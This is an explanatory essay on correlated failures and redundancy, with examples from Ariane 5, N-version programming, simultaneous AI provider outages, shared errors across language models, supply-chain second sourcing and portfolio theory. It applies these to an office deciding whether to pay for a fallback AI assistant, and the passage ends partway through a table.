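About 37 seconds after ignition, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The rocket's main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket broke up, destroying four scientific satellites.

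The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the designers had prepared for random hardware failures. The second unit would have been a good backup if a chip had burned out in the first, but it was useless against a software fault because both units received nearly the same input and ran the same instructions. A pair of units can therefore have a beta factor near zero for one cause and near 100% for another, and a single overall figure hides this difference.

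### Programs written separately

One possible remedy for Ariane's problem is to have different people write the software for each unit. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system takes a majority vote on the results. This could make the system much more reliable if the programs fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, in which each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared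 the answers with those of a reference program.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

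Majority voting still reduced failures about 19-fold. A single program failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, and a majority vote among three failed about 37 times. The vote would have failed only about once if the programs had failed independently, so the experiment refuted the assumption that separately written programs do so.

Critics objected that student programmers working on one small problem were a poor guide to professional practice. That is a fair reason not to use the tenfold excess to predict the size of the effect in other software. It is a weaker defense of the independence assumption, because practitioners had relied on that assumption without evidence that it held for professional teams.

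The programs failed together even though the programmers had not copied each other. Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later examined the faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In other cases, different errors caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already supplied a theory for this in 1985, in which some inputs are simply harder than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to AI systems that write and check code. If f and g are the chances that two channels fail on a particular job, then, averaging over all jobs:

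both fail = average f × average g + covariance of f and g

The covariance is positive when the two channels tend to fail often on the same jobs. Suppose assistants A and B each fail on 1% of the office's jobs. One job in ten is hard, and each assistant fails on 10% of the hard jobs and no others. Even if their failures are independent on any given hard job, they both fail on 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of all jobs. That is ten times the 0.01% that independence across all jobs predicts, and it can happen even if the assistants have different suppliers.

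Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that teams deliberately write by different methods. A job that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose A fails on a tenth of the legal contracts, B fails on a tenth of the poems, and each kind makes up a tenth of the work. Each still fails on 1% of jobs, but they never fail on the same one, whereas independent channels with those failure rates would both fail on 0.01% of jobs.

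The result shows what deliberate difference can achieve in principle, but a particular pair of methods may not achieve it. Airbus applied the idea in the A320, which has two main types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software from different suppliers.

### When AI providers go down together

The faulty configuration that blocked OpenAI's websites on 18 November 2025 came from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. According to the explanation Cloudflare published the same day, a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that its software used to recognise automated visitors. The software had a fixed limit on the number of entries and crashed when the file exceeded it.

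Cloudflare sent the same file to machines all over its network, so having many machines gave no protection. People had trouble reaching X, ChatGPT and Claude, among other services. Their owners compete with each other, but all three services relied on Cloudflare.

The outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to explain. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the assistant from SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI) all had trouble that morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below (Pacific Time) and the stated causes come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

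| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An unspecified infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error, fixed at about 8:17; no cause given for later errors |

The sources differ on when ChatGPT recovered. ITPro gives 9:15, but Engadget and the copy of OpenAI's status log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) give 9:55.

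SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because in May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that gave it more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic therefore rents computers from a company that sells a rival assistant.

Colossus 2, a second Memphis site, may be more relevant to the September outage. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of that data centre, whereas Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists only Anthropic for the older one. A failure at Colossus 2 could have hit Claude and Grok directly. A failure confined to Colossus 1 would explain Claude's trouble but not Grok's, unless the two sites shared some equipment. SpaceXAI did not specify the site in its apology.

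Claude and Grok started failing within seven minutes of each other, so a shared cause in Memphis is plausible. But Anthropic did not publicly link its outage to Memphis, and it also runs Claude on other companies' infrastructure. The status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) show that Anthropic's engineers had identified the cause within 15 minutes of the first notice, but they do not include what it was.

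The evidence that OpenAI's outage shared a cause with the others is weaker. It started 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and Cloudflare told ITPro that it was operating normally. Some commentators suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, the outages would have had no shared fault, but they still would not have been independent, because losing one assistant would have made losing another more likely. The delay fits this explanation, although a routing error can happen without a surge in demand.

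The overlap could also be a coincidence. In Ookla's figures for the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 disruption days and ChatGPT had two. If the two services' disruptions were independent, the expected number of shared days would be about 0.9 (39 × 2 / 90). A day when both had disruptions would therefore not be surprising, but overlapping outages of three services within a few hours are much less likely. Xinhua noted the day after the outages that no public information had confirmed a common cause.

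Whatever caused the outages to overlap, an office that used Claude and kept Grok as its fallback could have been without both for up to 2 hours and 46 minutes, though some requests probably got through. Two independent channels, each available 99% of the time, would on average take more than three years to accumulate that much joint downtime. If a shared fault caused the overlap and recurred once a year, it would imply a beta factor of about 3%.

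A tool that offers several companies' models doesn't necessarily protect users from simultaneous failures. 9to5Google reported that Cursor confirmed it had an outage because Claude and Grok were down. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a series of notices from Duke University's IT office, shows problems there with OpenAI's services and Claude at the same time.

Falling back to another model from the same provider has similar limits. Opus 4.8 stands in for Fable 5 when the filter blocks a request. It was on Anthropic's list of disrupted models on 3 September and was one of the last two to recover. Although it is a good fallback for blocked requests, it is a poor one when the infrastructure both models share fails.

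A shared data centre also creates a commercial dependency. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore reclaim capacity that a competitor relies on. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, for $920 million a month. There was no officially reported Gemini outage on 3 September, but a customer who chose Gemini to avoid depending on SpaceX might still have depended on it in part.

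Two AI assistants that share an outside supplier will not necessarily fail together. OpenAI had an outage of almost seven hours on 23 July 2026 after network maintenance went wrong at an infrastructure supplier, whose automatic defences against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. The original fault affected traffic in one region, so a rival using the same supplier elsewhere could have stayed up. Whether a customer loses both assistants at once depends on which parts of the supplier's system they share.

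### When AI models are wrong together

Two assistants can run on entirely separate infrastructure and still give the same wrong answer. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) consider a group of AI systems that vote on whether to approve a change to a computer system. If several stop responding, there may be too few votes to approve a good change, and if several make the same mistake, the group may approve a bad one. He and Yu set separate limits for these two risks because shared infrastructure can cause the outages, while shared training data can cause the mistakes.

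The office has the same two risks. A and B could be down at the same time, which matters when B is a fallback, or wrong in the same places, which matters when B checks A's work. The office will notice an outage, but if both assistants mistranslate a clause in the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using data from the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a larger dataset with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

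Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies could still agree closely. A Google model and one from Writer, an AI company with no publicly known link to Google, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

More accurate models also made more similar errors. By Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. But in the larger dataset, the same increase in accuracy added five points and a shared company added nearly seven.

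Whether a pair of stronger models is a worse safeguard than a pair of weaker ones depends on the measure. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, each weak model gets 400 wrong. Two of them miss 200 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to 100 of those. Each strong model gets 50 wrong. Two of them miss 30 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to 24 of those.

| Measure | Weak pair | Strong pair |
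|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, among questions both miss | 50% | 80% |
| Same wrong answer, among questions at least one misses | 17% | 34% |
| Questions both miss, relative to independence | 1.25 times | 12 times |
| Same wrong answer, among all questions | 10% | 2.4% |

Kim and colleagues use the measure in the top row. The strong models fail more alike by every relative measure, but they would give the office the same wrong answer much less often. Correlation can therefore rise while the number of joint errors falls. The higher correlation does mean that the second opinion adds less than its accuracy suggests.

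The measure in the top row is also weak because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If most people who miss a question choose the same plausible option, two models may both choose it without having anything special in common. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as having made the same error. Strong models miss few questions, so flawed or misleading questions probably make up a larger share of their joint errors.

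Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting wrong answers. They start with the measure in the second row, then subtract the agreement they would expect given each model's error rate and how often other models converge on the same wrong answer to that question. Because they also hold the models' capability fixed, their results address why some pairs of similarly capable models share more errors than others. The results neither confirm nor contradict Kim and colleagues on whether stronger models fail more alike.

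Tieman and Markou gave 38 models open-ended prompts and ran the responses through a file-compression program. If compressing two models' texts together saves a lot of space, the texts share patterns. They used this to measure the distance between each pair of models, adjusted for differences in how often each character appeared, and took the result as an estimate of how differently the models generate text. Pairs that were further apart tended to make fewer correlated errors. The rank correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though modest, averaging −0.22.

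The most different fifth of pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but they still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not by themselves help predict this agreement, so an office that picks a second assistant because its answers read differently may be choosing on the wrong basis.

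Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, returned to Knight and Leveson's question with AI models as the programmers. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected if the programs failed independently, a comparison similar to the one in the table's third row. They did not check whether the two programs produced the same wrong output, so their measure is closer to how often both programs fail at a job than to how often both make the same mistake.

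Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but still far more often than they would by chance. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain from independence. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request had much less effect than changing the model.

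Checking AI work with another AI is useful within these limits. In the invented strong pair, A makes 50 errors and B gives the same wrong answer on 24 of them, so comparing their answers would expose the other 26. Ghanem argues that using models from different vendors is only a partial remedy, since they may have learned from much of the same public text. Different kinds of checks can catch some of the remaining errors. For a translated contract, a simple program could verify that every number and date in the original also appears in the translation. A person can check the meaning, but Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's assessment before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

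## Second sources in supply chains

Keeping a second assistant that fails independently of the first takes money and effort. Manufacturers faced this tradeoff with parts long before offices faced it with software. One supplier is often cheaper and better than the rest, so buying everything from it makes sense when nothing goes wrong. A *second source* is another supplier that can deliver the same part or an acceptable substitute.

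### The Aisin fire

Early on 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at a factory in Kariya, Japan, owned by Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's closest suppliers. Within five hours it had wrecked the production lines for the P-valve, a part about the size of a pack of cigarettes that controls the pressure on a car's rear brakes. Nearly every Toyota needed one, and each cost between 770 and 1,400 yen. The factory had been making 32,500 a day, according to *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997), which draws on interviews with managers at six of the companies involved.

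Toyota had at least two suppliers for most parts, but Aisin had won 99% of the P-valve business on quality and price, according to *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant* (Reitman, Wall Street Journal, 1997). The other 1% came from Nisshin Kogyo, which could not have met the demand. Most Toyota plants held about four hours' supply of the valves, and Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the total stock at two or three days. By the Tuesday after the fire, practically all of Toyota's assembly plants had closed. Replacing Aisin's specialised machines would take months.

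Aisin sent its drawings to any company that might be able to help. About 70 firms started making valves, most of them for the first time. They used general-purpose machine tools, which were much slower. Denso, a large Toyota supplier, set aside about 40 machines and made 1,600 valves a day at first. Brother, a sewing machine maker, needed ten minutes to make each valve and five to inspect it. The first usable valves reached Toyota late on Wednesday, assembly lines began to reopen on Thursday, and by the following Monday all the plants were running at close to normal volume. A week later, Aisin itself was still making less than a tenth of the valves.

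Toyota lost production of about 72,000 vehicles but made up most of them with overtime and extra shifts. Nishiguchi and Beaudet still expected lasting losses of 20 to 30 billion yen, partly because the improvised valves cost so much to make. Suzuki, which also bought valves from Aisin, kept working because it had 34 days' stock and could build models that didn't need them.

Toyota therefore had a fallback that nobody had planned. Nishiguchi and Beaudet attribute it to years of joint problem-solving among Toyota's suppliers, who shared methods and trusted each other to settle the bill later. This is plausible, but they studied one network and one fire, with no comparable group of firms that lacked those habits. Brother succeeded, though slowly, which suggests that good drawings and general-purpose machines also helped.

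The rescue also depended on Aisin's cooperation. Aisin handed out drawings, materials and its few surviving drills, and the valve was a mature product with few secrets. Nishiguchi and Beaudet point out that a strike would have been very different, because trade unions would have treated production elsewhere as interference. An AI provider that withdraws a model doesn't give its customers' other suppliers the means to reproduce it.

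### The Philips fire

On 17 March 2000, lightning started a fire at a Philips chip factory in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Staff put it out in less than ten minutes, but smoke and soot damaged two of the plant's four cleanrooms, where even a little dust can ruin chips. Nokia and Ericsson, which together bought 40% of the plant's chips, were both about to launch new mobile phones that depended on those chips.

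Philips told Nokia and Ericsson to expect a delay of about a week. Ericsson had enough stock to cover that and was not alarmed. *Building a Resilient Organization* (Sheffi, 2006) recounts that Nokia put the chips on a watch list that required daily talks with Philips, and soon learned that full production was months away. Nokia pressed Philips to make chips in its other factories, paid other suppliers extra for quick work, and began redesigning its circuit boards to depend less on Philips.

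At Ericsson, the technician who took the call did not tell his supervisors until early April, according to a business-school case by Walker and Wilson. By the time the company understood the problem, Nokia had bought up the world's spare supply of the chips. Nokia lost no phone production. *The problem with mobile phones*, a page of Ericsson's official history, estimates that the company fell short by seven million phones.

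Nokia had also depended on the Albuquerque plant, so the difference was mostly in how fast it found alternatives. Those alternatives were limited, and the company that claimed them first left none for the other.

Ericsson's phone business was already in trouble when the fire badly hurt it, although writers on supply chains often say the fire drove the company out of phones. The trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive puts Ericsson's losses from the fire at $400 million, a little under four billion kronor at the time. Ericsson reported that its phone division lost 24 billion kronor in 2000, half of it from restructuring. The company's board was also complaining about battery life and the lack of models with built-in aerials. In 2001 Ericsson moved its phones into a joint venture with Sony.

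Ericsson then changed how it bought parts for its remaining business, telephone network equipment. According to *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020), the company uses two contract manufacturers where one would be enough, and wants at least two sources for 80% of the volume in every product. When an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan in March 2011, one damaged supplier was making 36 components for Ericsson, and 30 of them had a second source. Ericsson used its stock first, then bought on the open market until the second sources could increase production. It met its delivery plan fairly well, except in one week about ten weeks after the earthquake.

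### Stock or a second supplier

Suzuki's stock would not have lasted through a six-month stoppage, but a second source would have been an expensive way to avoid a one-day stoppage. Tomlin (2006), in *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, worked out when each kind of protection is better. In Tomlin's model, a firm can buy a part from a cheap supplier that sometimes stops delivering or from a more expensive one that never does. It can also hold stock, or do nothing and accept the losses. If the reliable supplier can increase its output quickly, the firm can also buy from the cheap supplier and switch in an emergency.

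Even if the cheap supplier works the same share of the time, holding stock becomes less attractive and using the reliable supplier more attractive as stoppages become rarer and longer.

As a simplified example, suppose a workshop loses 100 units for every day it stands idle, and its cheap supplier is down 1% of the time. Storing one day's worth of parts costs 0.1 units a day, and buying from the reliable supplier costs an extra 0.5 units a day. The table gives the average daily cost of each choice, assuming the workshop knows how long a stoppage will last and holds just enough stock to cover it.

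| Stoppages | Hold stock | Buy from the reliable supplier | Accept the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in every 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 days in every 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 days in every 2,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The workshop has to pay to hold 20 days' stock throughout the 2,000 days, although it needs that stock only once. The reliable supplier's extra charge is the same however the stoppages are arranged. Sheffi makes a similar point about rare disasters, and adds that large stocks encourage sloppiness, because a worker who finds a faulty part can take another from the pile.

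Tomlin's result doesn't apply directly to the office with its three channels. In the simplest version of the model, where the reliable supplier cannot expand, a firm that cares only about average cost buys either everything or nothing from that supplier. Even if B never failed, moving all the office's work from A to B would cost 40 units a day to avoid an average loss of one unit a day. The emergency switch suits the office, and Tomlin finds that it is often part of the best strategy. But it works only if B can take on the extra work at short notice, which is doubtful on a day when thousands of A's other customers want the same thing.

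Apart from a few standard letters, the office also cannot prepare answers before clients ask their questions. But its deadlines have some slack. If A is down for three hours, most of the work can wait until the afternoon. If A is down for 20 working days and the office can then do a quarter more work than usual, it will need 80 working days to catch up, provided its clients have not left. If A is withdrawn permanently, waiting will never get the work done. Slack in the deadlines therefore protects well against short outages but hardly at all against withdrawal, even if both contribute equally to the average unavailability.

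### Hold-up and the price ceiling

A second source can be valuable even if the main supplier never stops delivering. Once a buyer has arranged its work around one supplier, that supplier can raise its price, because switching would cost the buyer more than paying the increase. Economists call this *hold-up*. Land Rover faced something similar in December 2001, when the only maker of chassis for its Discovery model went bankrupt. Sheffi reports that Land Rover had to pay off some of that company's debts to restart deliveries.

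In the office, A produces work worth 100 units a day. Suppose that the only alternative is manual work, which is worth 20 and costs nothing extra. The office will then pay up to 80 a day for A, since at that price it keeps 20 either way. If B is also available, free of charge and worth 60, the office will pay no more than 40. The ceiling on A's price is:

highest price for A = worth of A − net worth of the best alternative

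B has lowered A's maximum price by 40 units a day without doing any work. Even if the office paid B 10 a day to stay ready, it would still be 30 a day better off than if A charged the full 80. A can charge more if switching is difficult. If moving to B would cost the office the equivalent of 15 units a day in retraining and lost templates, A could charge 55.

Manufacturers can create this kind of ceiling themselves. Beladi and Mukherjee (2008), in *Strategic bi-sourcing*, show that a firm can profit from making some of its supply of a part in-house, even if it is less efficient than its supplier, because this lowers the supplier's price. The office's manual work has a similar effect.

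These ceilings assume that A's provider sets a price for each customer and knows what that customer's alternatives are, but AI subscriptions usually have one published price. Suppose that 100 offices are identical except that only some of them keep B, and that serving another customer costs A's provider nothing. If 30 offices have B, the provider earns 5,600 a day by charging the other 70 offices 80 each, and only 4,000 by charging all 100 offices 40. It will charge 80, and the 30 offices will gain by using B. If 60 offices have B, a price of 80 brings in only 3,200 a day, so the provider will charge 40. The 40 offices without B then also save 40 a day because of backups that other offices pay for.

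### Why a monopolist may invite a rival

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a dominant supplier can benefit from helping to create a second source for its customers. Customers often have to spend money on things like training or new equipment before they can use a new product. If they expect the supplier to raise its price afterward, they may never adopt the product. The supplier would like to promise low prices, but customers have no reason to believe the promise because the supplier will profit from breaking it.

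In an invented two-period example, a new product is worth 80 more to a customer in each period than the old method, and setting it up costs the customer 100. A monopolist will charge 80 in the second period, leaving the customer no gain from that period. To recover the setup cost, the customer would need a first-period price of minus 20. Paying people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never used the product, so the monopolist makes no sale.

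Now suppose the monopolist licenses its design to a competitor who will start selling in the second period. Competition will push the second-period price towards zero, which leaves the customer with 80 from that period. The customer will therefore pay up to 60 in the first period, and the monopolist earns 60 instead of nothing.

If setup costs are only 50, the monopolist doesn't need the rival. It can charge 30 in the first period and 80 in the second, for a total of 110, and the customer will just break even. Farrell and Gallini likewise find that the commitment increases profits when setup costs are large, but that the monopolist can typically do as well without it when they are small.

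Intel created a second source in the early 1980s by licensing AMD to make its processors, when IBM wanted more than one supplier for the chips in its personal computers. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights does something similar, since other companies can then run the model and compete on price. Selling a model through several cloud companies gives customers much less redundancy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude Fable 5, but none could supply it while the government's order was in force.

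### Why firms hold too little redundancy

Firms decide how much to spend on backup suppliers based on their own profits. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) conclude in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* that these decisions generally don't produce a reliable economy.

In their model, each firm needs several different inputs and has several possible suppliers for each one. Each link to a supplier works with probability *x*, which the firm can raise by spending money, for instance on finding more suppliers or getting to know the ones it has. A firm can produce only if it has, for every input, at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce. Those suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way, and so on for many layers. If each supplier can produce with probability *r*, and the firm needs *m* inputs with *n* possible suppliers for each, then:

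chance that the firm can produce = (1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ)ᵐ

Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from suppliers that always work, gives the reliability of firms in each successive layer of the network. With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the results change abruptly when *x* is just above 84%. At 90%, about 97% of firms can produce, however many layers there are. At 85%, about 86% can. At 80%, the share falls with every layer and reaches 1.4% by the fourteenth. Elliott and colleagues call this sudden drop a precipice.

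A planner who wanted to maximise total output net of costs would never leave the network near the edge, because a little more spending there would bring an enormous gain. But individual firms can settle there under a wide range of conditions. A firm that makes itself more reliable also helps its customers and their customers, but receives only part of the benefit. Some of its private gain comes at competitors' expense, which by itself could lead firms to spend too much. Elliott and colleagues prove that firms in their model nevertheless always spend too little, as long as the network produces anything.

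Small subsidies do little for a supply network on the edge of collapse, because firms cut their own spending by about as much as the subsidy adds. Large, permanent subsidies could move it to safety. Governments can also help by acting quickly after a shock, for example by relaxing rules that limit port capacity.

The model also implies that if one product is on the precipice, so is everything that depends on it. A part's price doesn't show how important it is, as carmakers learned from the P-valve and again in 2025. That September, the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, and China retaliated by blocking exports from its Dongguan plant. The chips cost fractions of a penny each, but Nissan and Honda had to cut production. BusinessWorld's *Nexperia chips upended auto supply chains* (2025) notes that the industry had promised to strengthen its supply lines after the shortages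 of 2020 and 2021.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AI assistants. The precipice appears only when firms need specialised inputs from particular suppliers. If they can buy from any supplier that is working, reliability falls smoothly as links get worse. An office that uses an assistant through a web page is close to that case, and one that has built its software around a single model is further from it. The model also assumes that no single supplier is large enough to affect the whole economy, so it probably understates the danger when one provider serves millions of firms or several providers share a hidden supplier.

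Even a weaker fallback can help. When Elliott and colleagues let firms in their model use inferior substitutes, disruptions still spread through the network, but the affected firms make lower-quality goods instead of stopping production.

### The case for a single supplier

After the fire, Toyota reportedly planned to keep buying almost all of its P-valves from Aisin. Kiyoshi Kinoshita, its general manager of production control, conceded to Reitman that relying on one source with almost no stock was a calculated risk, although Toyota had not accounted for fire. Another executive argued that spreading production across suppliers would require expensive milling machines at every site. Toyota decided instead to use fewer types of valve, which would save money and make it easier for another company to take over production.

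Sheffi lists four advantages of a single supplier. The supplier will share new ideas more freely if it doesn't have to worry about their reaching a competitor. The buyer has only one relationship to manage, can get a lower price by buying in volume, and receives more attention because it is a more important customer. But a buyer that relies on one supplier must know that supplier very well, including its finances and its own suppliers. Few customers of an AI provider could know it that well, and a small office will never be important enough to get extra attention.

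Using a single assistant does help the office in other ways. Staff learn one tool thoroughly and can share what they have learned. The office also keeps the eight units a day it would lose by sending a fifth of its work to B.

Companies can sometimes become more resilient in ways that pay for themselves even when nothing goes wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Supply Chain View of the Resilient Enterprise* calls redundancy a pure cost increase and recommends flexibility, which also helps a firm cope with routine changes in demand. Intel, for example, had built its factories to be identical, so it could move production between them when the SARS epidemic hit Southeast Asia in 2003. Similarly, the office can keep its instructions and templates in a form that any assistant can use, which makes it cheaper to switch to B and lowers the price that A can charge.

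Many Japanese carmakers use a compromise that Nishiguchi and Beaudet call parallel sourcing. A carmaker buys a part for one model from a single supplier and a slightly different version for another model from a competing supplier. Each supplier gets enough volume to be efficient. The carmaker can compare their performance and always has a second company that knows how to make something similar. The office could do the same by giving B all of one kind of work, preferably work that B does nearly as well as A.

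## What a weaker fallback is worth

The office's manager was right that on 99 days out of 100 the rival assistant, B, adds nothing that A can't do. The argument for paying for B anyway has four premises:

1. The office can lose A.
2. Some of the events that take A away leave B working.
3. The office can move its work to B quickly enough to matter.
4. B costs less to keep than the losses it prevents on average.

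If any of these is plainly false, the office should cancel B. In practice each is true to some degree, so the office should estimate how much B is worth.

The office can lose A, as customers of several providers found in 2026. Any estimate of how often per year a provider will withdraw everything an office relies on is a guess, because the withdrawals of 2026 removed single models or affected only the users of single products.

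### Why investors hold the worse asset

Investors have long had to ask whether two holdings will do badly at the same time. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) begins with an investor who cares only about expected return. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of its assets' expected returns, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and this investor never has a reason to prefer a mixture to the single best asset. The manager reasons the same way about A. Because people do diversify, and sensibly, Markowitz rejected this rule and proposed that investors also dislike variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value.

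Suppose there are two assets. A has the higher expected return, and the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are s_A and s_B. Their correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. If an investor who holds only A moves a little money into B, the variance of the portfolio falls as long as B's covariance with A is smaller than A's own variance:

r × s_A × s_B < s_A², or r < s_A / s_B

The least risky mix therefore includes some of B whenever the correlation is below the ratio of A's standard deviation to B's. This condition doesn't depend on B's expected return. If A has a standard deviation of 10%, and B has one of 20% and a lower expected return, the least risky mix still includes some of B as long as the correlation is below 0.5. If the two are uncorrelated, that mix puts 20% of the money in B and has a standard deviation of 8.9%, lower than that of either asset.

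*Portfolio Theory with Short Sales Constraints in a Simplified Setting*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example of two assets in which the one with the higher return is also riskier, with a standard deviation of 25.8% against 11.5%. The least risky mix excludes the higher-return asset once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.446. It always includes the lower-return asset, whose cut-off is 2.24, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

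The number of holdings in a portfolio matters less than how differently they behave. In Markowitz's example, sixty railway securities are less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities and mines. An office that subscribes to three AI assistants is likewise less diversified than it may seem, because the assistants resemble each other.

### Where the portfolio analogy fails

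A user of several channels relies on the best one that works, so the channels' outputs don't add up the way an investor's dividends from two companies do. On a day when A and B are both working, the office gives all the work to A and gets 100 units.

The difference is large enough to make the portfolio formula a bad guide. Suppose A and B are each down 1% of the time, independently, and ignore manual work for now. If the two assistants are treated as assets, the least risky fixed split would send 74% of the work to B.

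| Arrangement | Average earnings per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 99 | 9.9 |
| Fixed split, 26% to A and 74% to B | 69.9 | 5.1 |
| A, with B whenever A is down | 99.6 | 4.1 |

Keeping B in reserve does better on both measures than the supposedly least risky split. The split gives most of the work to the weaker assistant every day, and if either assistant fails, its share of the work goes undone.

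The value of the reserve is the average of the better channel on each day, less the average of A alone:

value of B = E[max(A, B)] − E[A]

Here that is 99.594 − 99, or about 0.6 units a day. The same quantity appears in the theory of options. Someone with both channels has A plus the right to swap it for B when B is worth more, and Margrabe's *The Value of an Option to Exchange One Asset for Another* prices that kind of right in financial markets. Margrabe proved that swapping before the financial option expires never benefits its holder. The office can swap whenever A fails and swap back afterwards, so its right is more like an insurance policy renewed every year. The portfolio investor dislikes variance, but the right to swap is worth more when A is less reliable.

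Computer scientists use the same subtraction to judge programs that solve hard search problems. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) describes how some competitions do this. Organisers build a selector that picks a program for each problem, then measure how much worse the selector does without one entrant. A program that looks weak alone can earn credit this way.

The office would underestimate the value of its fallbacks if it applied this test to each one separately. When A, B and manual work are all available, dropping manual work adds 0.5 units to the yearly loss from downtime, and dropping B adds 99. Dropping both adds 149, because each fallback reduces the loss from dropping the other.

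In *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2013), one algorithm dominates another if it is more likely to have finished by any given time. When runs are independent, a second copy of the dominant algorithm is always a better use of a spare processor than the weaker algorithm. But the office can't buy an independent second copy of A, because a second subscription stops whenever the first does, so a dominated channel can be worth having.

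### The break-even price for the office

Now bring manual work back, at 20 units a day, and assume that the office can always do it. When A is down, B adds only the difference between its 60 and that 20:

value of B per year = (60 − 20) × expected working days without A

The office works 250 days a year. At 1% downtime it is without A for 2.5 of those days, so B is worth 2.5 × 40 = 100 units a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year that A is withdrawn for good, and an office without B would need 60 working days to set up a replacement, B covers another 0.05 × 60 = 3 expected days a year, worth 120 units.

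B is therefore worth 220 units a year, and an office that is indifferent to risk should keep it if it costs less than that. These figures ignore B's own 1% downtime, which would reduce its value by about two units. The office earns almost 25,000 units a year with A, so the calculation supports spending up to a little under 1% of earnings on B. The calculation also leaves out any effect B has on the price of A, which could be much larger.

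The manager doesn't need an exact figure for the chance of withdrawal, only to decide whether it is above a threshold, which is easier. If B costs 150 a year, protection against downtime justifies 100 of that, and protection against withdrawal has to justify the other 50. It does so if the yearly chance of withdrawal is above 2.1%. If B costs 300, the threshold is 8.3%.

| Change to the assumptions | From downtime | From withdrawal | Value of B per year |
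|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| A is down only 0.1% of the time | 10 | 120 | 130 |
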